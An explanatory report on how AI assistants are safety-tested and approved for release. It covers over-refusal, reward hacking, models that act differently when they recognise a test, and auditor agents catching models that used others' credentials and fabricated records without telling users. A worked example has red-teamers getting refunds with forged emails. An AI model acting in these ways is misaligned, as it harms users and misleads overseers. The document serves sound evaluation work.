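NIST suggests that organisations may allocate resources according to severity and likelihood. Before testing, the retailer doesn't know how often its assistant will fail, but it can estimate how often each situation will arise (its exposure). It could multiply exposure by a severity weight, such as 1 for low, 10 for medium and 100 for high. Short English conversations about a child's dose, with an exposure of 2,000 and high severity, would score 2,000 × 100 = 200,000.

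This score ranks rare but deadly harms too low. A long English conversation with a suicidal customer scores only 10 × 100 = 1,000, while a cancelled order in a short English conversation scores 5,000. If the team had time to test 12 cells and chose the 12 with the highest scores, it would test for encouragement of suicide only in short English conversations.

The ticks mark cells chosen by a different rule. The team tests every cell in which someone could die, then the busiest cell in each of the other rows. This also comes to 12 cells, with at least one for every harm. If there is time for more, the team can use the score to choose the next cell, which here would be leaked addresses in long English conversations. Model developers have an even stronger reason to put severity first, because would-be bioterrorists make up a tiny share of their users.

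A retailer can estimate exposure from old chats with human staff, and a model developer can use records of live conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude labels potentially harmful conversations by category and priority. On Claude Fable 5, the system identified 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Counts based on such labels would be too low, particularly for misuse that people try to disguise.

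The team also has to vary the tests within each cell. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends cases of different severity, which in the suicide row could range from a passing remark about feeling hopeless to an immediate plan. It also points out that slang, coded terms and crisis services differ between regions. A Spanish test that only translates the English one could miss the words people actually use, or give full marks to a response that recommends a helpline they can't call.

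The pairings in the table are guesses and may miss some cases. For example, a child might ask about a dose without a parent present, or a fraudster might pose as someone in distress. The team can check for such cases by testing a few of the other 456 combinations, chosen at random.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A model that refused every request would pass any test that counted only harmful answers. Early safety training sometimes pushed models toward refusing too much. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made models such as LLaMA substantially safer, but too many made them start refusing safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. In the paper's example, a model declines to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

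When someone is suicidal, a refusal can be harmful. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that a model could score well on a refusal test by declining every question about suicide and self-harm (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Such a model would fail to support a person in crisis or direct them to human help. A refusal rate would also count a curt rejection the same as a reply that withheld dangerous details, acknowledged the person's distress and offered a crisis line.

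For this harm, testers therefore need to judge whether the whole reply was appropriate. Anthropic has published such results for some of its earlier models. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.1.

In other areas, testers can write matched pairs of requests. In an example from Anthropic, reported by Business Standard, a model should refuse to give instructions for a cyberattack but explain how an organisation can protect itself against one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that likewise uses harmful and harmless requests of the same type. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals.

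A combined score is convenient for ranking models, but it can hide a decline in one rate behind an improvement in the other, so a team deciding on a release needs both rates. Reducing one error does not always increase the other. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*, Anthropic reduced unnecessary refusals in Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 45% while keeping strong safeguards in place.

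For each row of the retailer's table, the team should also test harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. It should check that an honest customer with an unusual story still gets a refund, and that a parent who asks about a dose gets the instructions on the leaflet. If the assistant refuses to discuss medicines at all, the parent may guess the dose.

### Fixed lists and open-ended search

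The main advantage of a fixed list is that it makes models easier to compare. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Developers that reported safety results usually chose a narrow set of tests, so buyers could not easily compare their models. *HELM Safety* ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models.

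Giving models the same tests can reveal large differences between them. Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. iAfrica reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of the models tested, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Comparing company reports that used different tests could not have shown this gap.

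Comparing models works best for harms that people agree on. Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns. It left out bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgment, and privacy, which depends heavily on context. This makes sense for a ranking, but a retailer that used the ranking as its list of harms would never test whether its system leaks addresses. Artificial Analysis also tests open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) without safety filters, so the results may not match those of a finished product.

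A fixed list of harms covers only those that someone has already thought of. In an open-ended search, people or AI agents try many situations and look for any behaviour that seems wrong. OpenAI uses agents to provoke misbehaviour in its models, alongside fixed evaluations and observation of models in use. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations to look for substantial misalignment in models from six companies, including its own.

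Such searches are a poor way to measure how often customers would encounter a failure. Ten failures found in a week may reflect a dangerous model or a talented tester. Testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Two searches are also hard to compare, because the testers in each follow up whatever looks promising.

The two methods therefore work best together. When OpenAI finds a new kind of failure, it often creates a fixed evaluation for it to run on later models. The retailer can do the same on a smaller scale. If a red-teamer finds that the assistant pressures hesitant customers into buying extra medicine, the team can add a row to its coverage table and test for that behaviour whenever a relevant change comes up for approval.

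## How are the tests run, and what does a pass show?

Once the retailer has chosen its harms, it has to decide what to ask the assistant about each one, how often to ask, and which answers count as failures. These choices affect the result, but there is little scientific consensus on how to make them, according to *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. In November 2026, Anthropic published its own recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

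### Designing the test

According to Business Standard, Anthropic wants an evaluation to begin with a clearly defined question about behaviour. Anthropic separates observational tests, which measure how a model behaves, from causal tests, which measure whether an intervention changed that behaviour. The retailer runs an observational test when it counts how often the assistant gives a wrong dose. If the retailer then adds "Always check the leaflet" to the system prompt and the count falls, the new line may not be the reason, because the supplier could have updated the model in the same week. A causal test would run the assistant with and without the line, with everything else kept the same.

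The team also has to decide what counts as a wrong answer before it sees any. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations recommends breaking a complicated judgment into separate pass-or-fail questions. For a question about a child's dose, a pharmacist might check whether the assistant asked for the child's weight and whether the dose it gave matched the leaflet. If graders gave a single mark out of ten instead, each would have to decide how much it matters that the assistant didn't ask for the weight.

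Details that look trivial can change a score. Ryan reports that Anthropic warns results may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on how the test arranges the options. Parents type their questions into the shop's chat window, so the test should use the same window. A test that goes straight to the rented model would bypass the retailer's instructions and filters.

### Fixed prompts and regression tests

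The simplest method uses a fixed set of prompts. The team writes them, or adapts them from old customer chats, and records what a good answer must contain. The team then freezes the system, runs each prompt several times, grades the answers and compares the failure rate with the limit in the proposal. Anthropic's *Create strong empirical evaluations*, a guide for product builders, recommends prompts that mirror real use, including awkward cases such as ambiguous questions, very long messages and requests about data that doesn't exist. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on an order number that the shop never issued.

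For a regression test, the team runs the same test set on the current version and the new one. It should test both versions at the same time and with the same grader, because an old score may reflect an earlier grader or different serving software.

Fixed sets make it easy to catch the return of a known fault, but they can't reveal a fault that none of their prompts trigger. They can also become less informative over time, because if the prompts leak into training data, a model may score well by recognising them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private for this reason. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved check found 11 problems with unintended solutions. The model still solved eight of the 11 with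 the leaks removed, so the leaks hardly affected the score, but Anthropic had to rerun the problems to establish this.

Passing many fixed test sets may add less evidence than it seems to. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused, how truthful they were, and how they handled harms that depend on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. The method can also detect when a supplier has changed the model behind its service. The retailer might therefore use such a short set for its scheduled checks, though the set would miss rare faults.

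### Simulated conversations and red-teaming

A model that gives a safe first answer may give a harmful one after several follow-up questions. Anthropic tests for this by having another model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The retailer could, for example, have its simulated user play a tired father who wants to double a dose because the first one didn't work. It would run the scenario many times and have a grader read each full conversation.

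Under Anthropic's rule, one inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation, so longer conversations have more chances to fail. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 9.6% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A failure rate per conversation therefore means little unless the team also reports the number of turns.

Simulated users may explain themselves more clearly than a frightened parent would, or give up sooner than a determined fraudster. Under Anthropic's wellbeing guidance, evaluators should state such differences and check simulations against real use where they can. Some developers also test a new model by replaying real conversations.

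Red-teamers work toward a goal without a script. One might begin by asking for a refund they aren't owed, then claim to be a manager, and build on whichever attempt gets furthest. The team records each successful attack in full and repeats it to see how often it works. OpenAI gives similar work to auditor agents, which can change the task and its environment between attempts. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to complete a task, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

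Red-teamers can find failures that ordinary prompts would almost never produce, but their success rate doesn't show how often customers will encounter them.

### Capability tests and tests of safeguards

Capability tests measure the most a model can do, whereas the tests above measure what it tends to do. Testers choose a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, and give the model good tools and many attempts. They often switch off its safeguards, because a refusal would hide the ability. If the model still fails, its developer can argue that it is too weak to cause that harm, even if someone evades its safeguards. The argument depends on how hard the testers tried, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or tool.

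Testing without safeguards can be dangerous. Ryan reports that Anthropic hardened its evaluation environments after its own incidents. The company temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, and it now monitors tests of web search in real time.

Capability tests also stop being useful once a model can solve nearly all the tasks, because the developer can no longer point to failures as evidence of safety. This happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy for Claude Opus 4.6. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic had instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company concluded from the survey that the model could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. People who do the work are well placed to judge, but 16 is a small sample, and employees have a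 stake in the answer.

To test safeguards, testers leave the protections switched on, try attacks that have worked elsewhere, and count how many succeed. Suppose the retailer's assistant refuses 95% of attempts to obtain another customer's address, and an output filter blocks 90% of the addresses the assistant does reveal. If the two layers failed independently, 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of attempts would succeed. But an attacker who asks for the address spelled backwards might defeat both layers, so the team has to measure how often attacks succeed against the whole system.

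Attackers can also try more than once. Gray Swan put the chance that one attempt would get past the safeguards against chemical misuse at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.943¹⁵, or about 59%, for Gemini and 19% for Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a safeguard may stop every variant of the same trick. Testers therefore have to measure repeated attempts directly, as Gray Swan does for prompt injection.

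### Expert use and small A/B tests

Experienced people can notice faults that are hard to turn into a test. In a hands-on session, staff or outside specialists use the new version for realistic work, ideally alongside the old one and without knowing which is which. A pharmacist, for example, might notice that the new version sounds too certain about a drug interaction. Participants should write down their views before discussing them, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the rest. A dozen people are unlikely to encounter a rare failure, and another dozen might form a different impression, so these sessions are better for raising concerns than for resolving them.

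Once the new version has passed the other tests, the retailer can run a small A/B test. It might assign 1% of customers to the new version at random and compare the two groups' complaints, refunds and requests for a human. Because assignment is random, the test can show whether the new version caused a difference between the groups. It also exposes the new version to questions from real customers that no tester imagined.

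This method works far better for mistakes the shop can correct, such as a refused refund, than for wrong doses. It also detects only what the shop records. A customer who happily follows bad advice won't complain, and emotional dependence on an assistant may develop only after the test ends.

### How many trials are enough?

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

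(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million similar conversations. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation for other sample sizes.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
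| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

As a rough guide, Anthropic's wellbeing guidance suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn evaluations and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. Tests of that size can find common faults, but they are much too small to show that an assistant almost never encourages suicide.

Repeated runs of the same prompt add less evidence than new prompts do. If the retailer runs 300 prompts ten times each, it gets 3,000 answers, but if the assistant always handles a given prompt in the same way, they count as only 300 trials, and the bound is 1%. When answers to the same prompt are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 answers count as about 545 trials, and the bound is roughly 0.55%.

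Detecting a small difference between two versions takes many more trials. Suppose the current version fails 1.0% of the time and the team wants to detect a rise to 1.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting a change in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the test's "power"). The number of trials it needs for each version is approximately

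n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen error rate and power. For 1.0% and 1.5%, n is about 7,750. With only 1,000 trials per version, the team would detect the rise about 17% of the time. A jump from 1% to 5% needs only about 280 trials per version.

These numbers limit what a small A/B test can detect. If the assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month and the new version receives 1% of them, the retailer would need almost four months to collect 7,750.

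Testing both versions on the same prompts can make a decline easier to detect. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 1,000 prompts, and the new version fails those 10 and five others. If the versions were equally good, all five differences would favor the same version only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). If the new version had instead fixed eight old failures and added 13 new ones, the totals would still be 10 and 15, but the evidence of a decline would be much weaker. In either case, someone should read the new failures, because one potentially fatal answer may matter more than the totals.

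Teams also have to allow for the number of comparisons they make. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 0.25% level for each comparison brings that chance down to about 5%, but detecting the rise from 1.0% to 1.5% would then take about 14,750 trials per version.

When the harm is deadly, missing a real decline is worse than investigating a false alarm. The retailer would do better to keep the 5% level and use fresh prompts to repeat any comparison that raises an alarm. If the first alarm was due to chance, the repeat has only a 2.5% probability of raising another in the same direction. The proposal should limit the number of repeats, or the team could keep testing until a repeat raised no alarm.

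Anthropic recommends reporting statistical uncertainty so that readers can tell a real improvement from noise. It also wants developers to document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

### Graders that make mistakes

Comparing two versions with 7,750 trials each produces 15,500 answers, too many for people to read before every release, so developers often have another model grade them. The grader receives a conversation and a rubric (a written list of criteria) and returns a verdict. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has warned that such graders can favour longer responses or models from their own developer. They may also pass an answer that contains harmful information because the answer includes a warning.

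To measure these errors, people grade a sample of the same answers. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the model grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the grader will flag a share p of all answers:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

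θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978, corrects a measured failure rate for the grader's errors. If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of answers as failures, the estimated true failure rate is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 114 would be real failures, and the grader would catch 102 of them. It would also flag 198 good answers, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

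The correction is only as reliable as the estimates of the grader's accuracy. If people labelled 100 acceptable answers and the grader passed 98, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.8%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval with the corrected rate, and a way to choose which examples people label to narrow the interval.

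*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a real grader. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar ones (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 others (96.8%). The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, varying the sample of papers and the grader's accuracy, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

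With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined whether titles that language models recommended were in the catalogues they were supposed to come from. For the MovieLens film catalogue, only three labelled titles were missing, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labelling form also showed people the model grader's verdict, which could have biased their labels towards it. The retailer's pharmacists should therefore grade answers before they see the model grader's verdict.

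A grader can also be more accurate on one version than on another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same accuracy estimates for both can bias the comparison, especially when the grader is weak. Suppose the retailer's old and new versions both have a true failure rate of 1.1%, but the new one adds more warnings and the grader catches only 60% of its failures. The grader would flag 2.7% of the new version's answers, and correcting that figure with the old sensitivity of 90% would give an estimated failure rate of about 0.75%, roughly a third below the true rate. People therefore have to label answers from both versions.

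Even a good grader produces mostly false flags when failures are rare. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's system for labelling harmful conversations has a detection rate of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the system would correctly flag about 780 conversations in a million and wrongly flag 9,990. Its real accuracy is also uncertain, because both rates were measured against another classifier's verdicts, which may be wrong.

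### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will almost never appear in a test of 3,000, but a popular chatbot could produce it every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They began with each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer to that prompt will show the harmful behaviour. If a prompt produces harmful instructions once in 10,000 answers, its elicitation probability is 0.01%, and a tester who tries it once will probably record a pass.

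Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a deployment larger than the test is likely to include worse prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory suggests that −log Q(n) should shrink by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The researchers estimate this pattern by fitting a straight line, on a transformed scale, to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

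Suppose, for example, that Q is 0.01% for one prompt in 100 and 0.1% for one in 1,000. The negative natural logarithms are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Applying it again gives 5.2, or a probability of 0.56%, for one prompt in 10,000. Applying it once more gives 3.9, or about 2.1%, for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore be used to predict that the next 100,000 will include one that works about once in 50 tries.

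To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence.

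Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate without generating whole answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, but attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also tested deployments no more than about 1,000 times larger than the test set, so their results don't show that the pattern holds for billions of queries.

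Later work has looked for ways to estimate these probabilities with less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per prompt. They gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. A model graded the answers, so some of this increase may come from grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 safe answers, about 63% of the requests that the model always handled safely would still appear to fail at least once.

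Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computing power. Angell and colleagues therefore altered the models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model. If the altered model gives a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10 and the original with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the answer counts as 0.0001 of a failure. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

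It requires access to the model's internals, however, so the retailer could not use it on a rented model. Rewording a request could also change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. Estimates from a set of requests better predicted harm on new requests.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour using only a model's answers. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, searches for similar prompts that produce even more extreme ones, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the most extreme tenth, the behaviour it reaches has a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, among the original random prompts. The researchers obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4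 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they measured only excessively long or repetitive answers, and they caution that the probabilities don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment, since the random prompts are not a sample of what customers ask.

### What a pass allows a team to claim

The main difficulty is making sure that results show much beyond the specific settings in which researchers test a model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems, says this is very hard.

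After a pass, the retailer could claim that one version of its assistant, with a stated system prompt, model version and set of tools, gave no wrong doses in 3,000 independent conversations sampled from a stated set of parents' questions. If the grader caught every wrong dose, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for such questions would be 0.1%. If it caught only 90% of them, the bound would be about 0.11%.

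To claim that the assistant will be safe for parents next month, the retailer must also assume that parents will ask questions like those in the tests, that the supplier won't change the model, and that the assistant doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify such assumptions in any safety plan. The retailer could support the first assumption by comparing its test questions with recent chats, and the second by getting the supplier to agree to keep the model version fixed.

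## How do test results lead to a decision to release?

A test can show that an assistant probably gives wrong doses less than 0.1% of the time, but someone has to decide whether 0.1% is low enough, often after months of work and with a launch date approaching. An approval gate sets the procedure beforehand, so that the deadline has less influence on the decision.

### The parts of a gate

A release criterion needs to be specific enough to block a release. It should state the test, the number of trials, the result that blocks the change, and the next step if the result is unclear. "The assistant must handle refunds safely" is too vague, because supporters of the release can always argue that the assistant meets it.

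Reviewers also need a complete record of the tests. If the team ran one test four times and the system passed once, all four results belong in the record. The record also includes the risk assessment of each problem, which should cover who would suffer.

One named person has to decide whether to release the system, or everyone involved can assume that someone else weighed the risk. Specialists can advise that person, who shouldn't report to the manager responsible for the launch. The person deciding writes down their reasons, including an answer to the strongest objection, so that others can later compare them with what happened. Some laws also require such records.

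An approval can carry conditions, such as a cap on the number of users. The approval process also needs a rule for exceptions, because waiting for every test is sometimes more dangerous than skipping some, as when a broken safety filter needs urgent repair. The rule should specify who can grant an exception (someone more senior than the usual approver), which tests remain compulsory, and when the exception expires.

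### A new model and the power to issue refunds

Suppose the retailer's supplier will withdraw the model behind the support assistant on 1 March, so the retailer has to move to a newer one. The product manager wants to use the same release to let the assistant issue refunds of up to $100. The retailer doesn't sell medicine yet, and all the figures below are invented.

In early January, the product manager files a change request that identifies the exact version of the new model and describes the refund tool and the new instructions. It lists the worst plausible outcomes, including fraud, leaked addresses and a harmful reply to a customer in distress. It also describes how to undo the change. The shop can go back to the old model until 1 March, but after that it can only withdraw the permission to issue refunds. The request puts the change in tier 3, so the team has to test every relevant harm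 category.

Because two things are changing at once, the testers try three versions: the old model with the refund tool, the new model without it, and the new model with it. If only one version fails, they will have a good idea of the cause. The table gives the results for the new model with the tool.

| Test | Result that blocks release | First round | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the tool for more than $100 | Any payment in 200 tries | 0 | 0 |
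| Attempts to get an undeserved refund | More than 5 successes in 1,000 | **31** | 3 |
| Honest refund requests | More than 30 wrongly refused in 1,000 | 12 | 27 |
| Attempts to get another customer's address | Any success in 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's name | One group refused at least 10 more times than the other in 1,000 pairs | 4 more | 3 more |
| Conversations with customers who mention suicide | Any harmful reply in 300 | 0 | 0 |
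| Existing tasks, such as tracing a parcel | Success rate more than 1 percentage point below the old model's | 0.8 points above | 0.7 points above |

The finance team chose the limit of five undeserved refunds because it could tolerate a true rate of about 1%. An assistant that gave in to 1.05% of attacks would pass this test only about 5% of the time.

The new assistant gave in 31 times. In 26 of those cases, the attacker had pasted in a forged courier email saying the parcel was lost, and the assistant accepted it as proof. The old model with the same tool gave in nine times, so the new model made the problem worse, but neither version would have passed.

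In the risk assessment, the team estimates from the shop's records that customers try to get refunds for goods they never bought in about 450 conversations a month. Word of an easy refund could spread, so the team assumes a tenfold increase, to 4,500. If real fraudsters succeeded as often as the testers did, in 3.1% of attempts, the shop would give about 140 undeserved refunds a month, costing up to $14,000.

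The product manager argues that the assistant would save more than that in staff time. This may be true, and a shop could reasonably have chosen a looser limit in January. But the manager made this argument only after the assistant had failed, so the head of risk refuses an exception and asks for a fix.

The team first adds an instruction not to accept documents from customers as proof. In a quick trial, successful attacks fall from 31 to 11, which is still too many. The team then changes the tool itself so that it checks the courier's records and pays only if the parcel is listed there as lost or returned. The original 31 attacks no longer work. Of 1,000 newly written attacks, three succeed. In all three, the customer claims to have returned an item but sends back an empty box, a trick that also works on human staff.

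The tool can now read courier records, which contain addresses, so the testers have to repeat the address test. They also repeat all the others and find that the assistant now wrongly refuses 27 honest requests, up from 12, because the courier's records can be a day out of date. The result is still within the limit, but it is worse for honest customers than before the repair.

The numbers don't include everything the shop has learned. Eight support staff tried the new version, and four thought it gave in too easily to angry customers. None of the limits covers this, so the head of risk asks for 200 simulated conversations with angry customers. In nine of them, the assistant promises a phone call that nobody is scheduled to make.

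The head of risk approves the change with conditions, noting in the written reasons that 300 conversations without a harmful reply are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% when customers mention suicide. The approval therefore relies partly on an existing filter that passes those conversations to trained staff. The finance director separately accepts the remaining loss from fraud. Three successful attempts in 1,000 give a 95% upper bound of about 0.78%, or about 35 undeserved refunds in 4,500 attempts, which would cost up to $3,500 a month.

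The conditions are as follows:

- The new version handles 1% of conversations for two weeks, then 10%, then all of them.
- Each customer can receive one automatic refund a month.
- When the tool refuses a refund, a member of staff looks at the request, so an honest customer faces a delay instead of a loss.
- The support desk honours any phone call the assistant promises, and the team writes a blocking evaluation for false promises before the next release.
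- Any supervisor on the support desk can switch off automatic refunds without asking permission.
- The approval lapses if the supplier changes the model.

The first stage can reveal a broken tool, but it will show little about fraud. The whole shop gets 450 fraud attempts a month, so 1% of conversations would include about two in a fortnight. Finance staff therefore have to keep checking refunds at the later stages.

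If the assistant had still been failing at the end of February, the shop could have moved to the new model without the refund tool. That version had passed its own tests, and staff would have kept handling refunds. Having this fallback made it easier to refuse the exception.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's main procedure for releases with a risk of severe harm is its *Preparedness Framework*, Version 2 of which dates from April 2025. In a separate governance document published for regulators in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

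Under version 2, OpenAI's staff begin with automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability, either High or Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat. Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.

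The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study.

A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well. Staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could contribute to severe harm, which safeguards address each route to harm, how well they work and what risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose other safeguards or conditions.

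However, the group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk and decide without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The advisers may therefore be independent of the team that built the product, but they depend on the executives who want to sell it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the executives' decisions, but only the board can reverse them.

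The framework leaves several important questions to discretion. The advisory group decides whether an ambiguous change falls under the framework. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework sets no numerical standard for "sufficiently". Outside experts test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

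OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its own safeguards must remain stronger than the other company's. This clause is the closest thing in the framework to a rule for exceptions. The framework also has a "fast track", but this is for urgent review when a danger develops quickly and doesn't let a product skip review.

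Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how the thresholds work when the evidence is incomplete. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on the model that was not done under stricter security requirements, before it had reached a final conclusion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

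OpenAI was cautious in acting before the evidence was conclusive, but its framework was incomplete. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the document did not define those safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it announced the rewrite only after concluding that Astra might already have done so. It therefore had to work out the requirements when it already had a model that might need to meet them, which is the situation that setting criteria in advance is supposed to prevent.

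OpenAI has since described protections for stages before release too. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers research and internal use as well as public release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic

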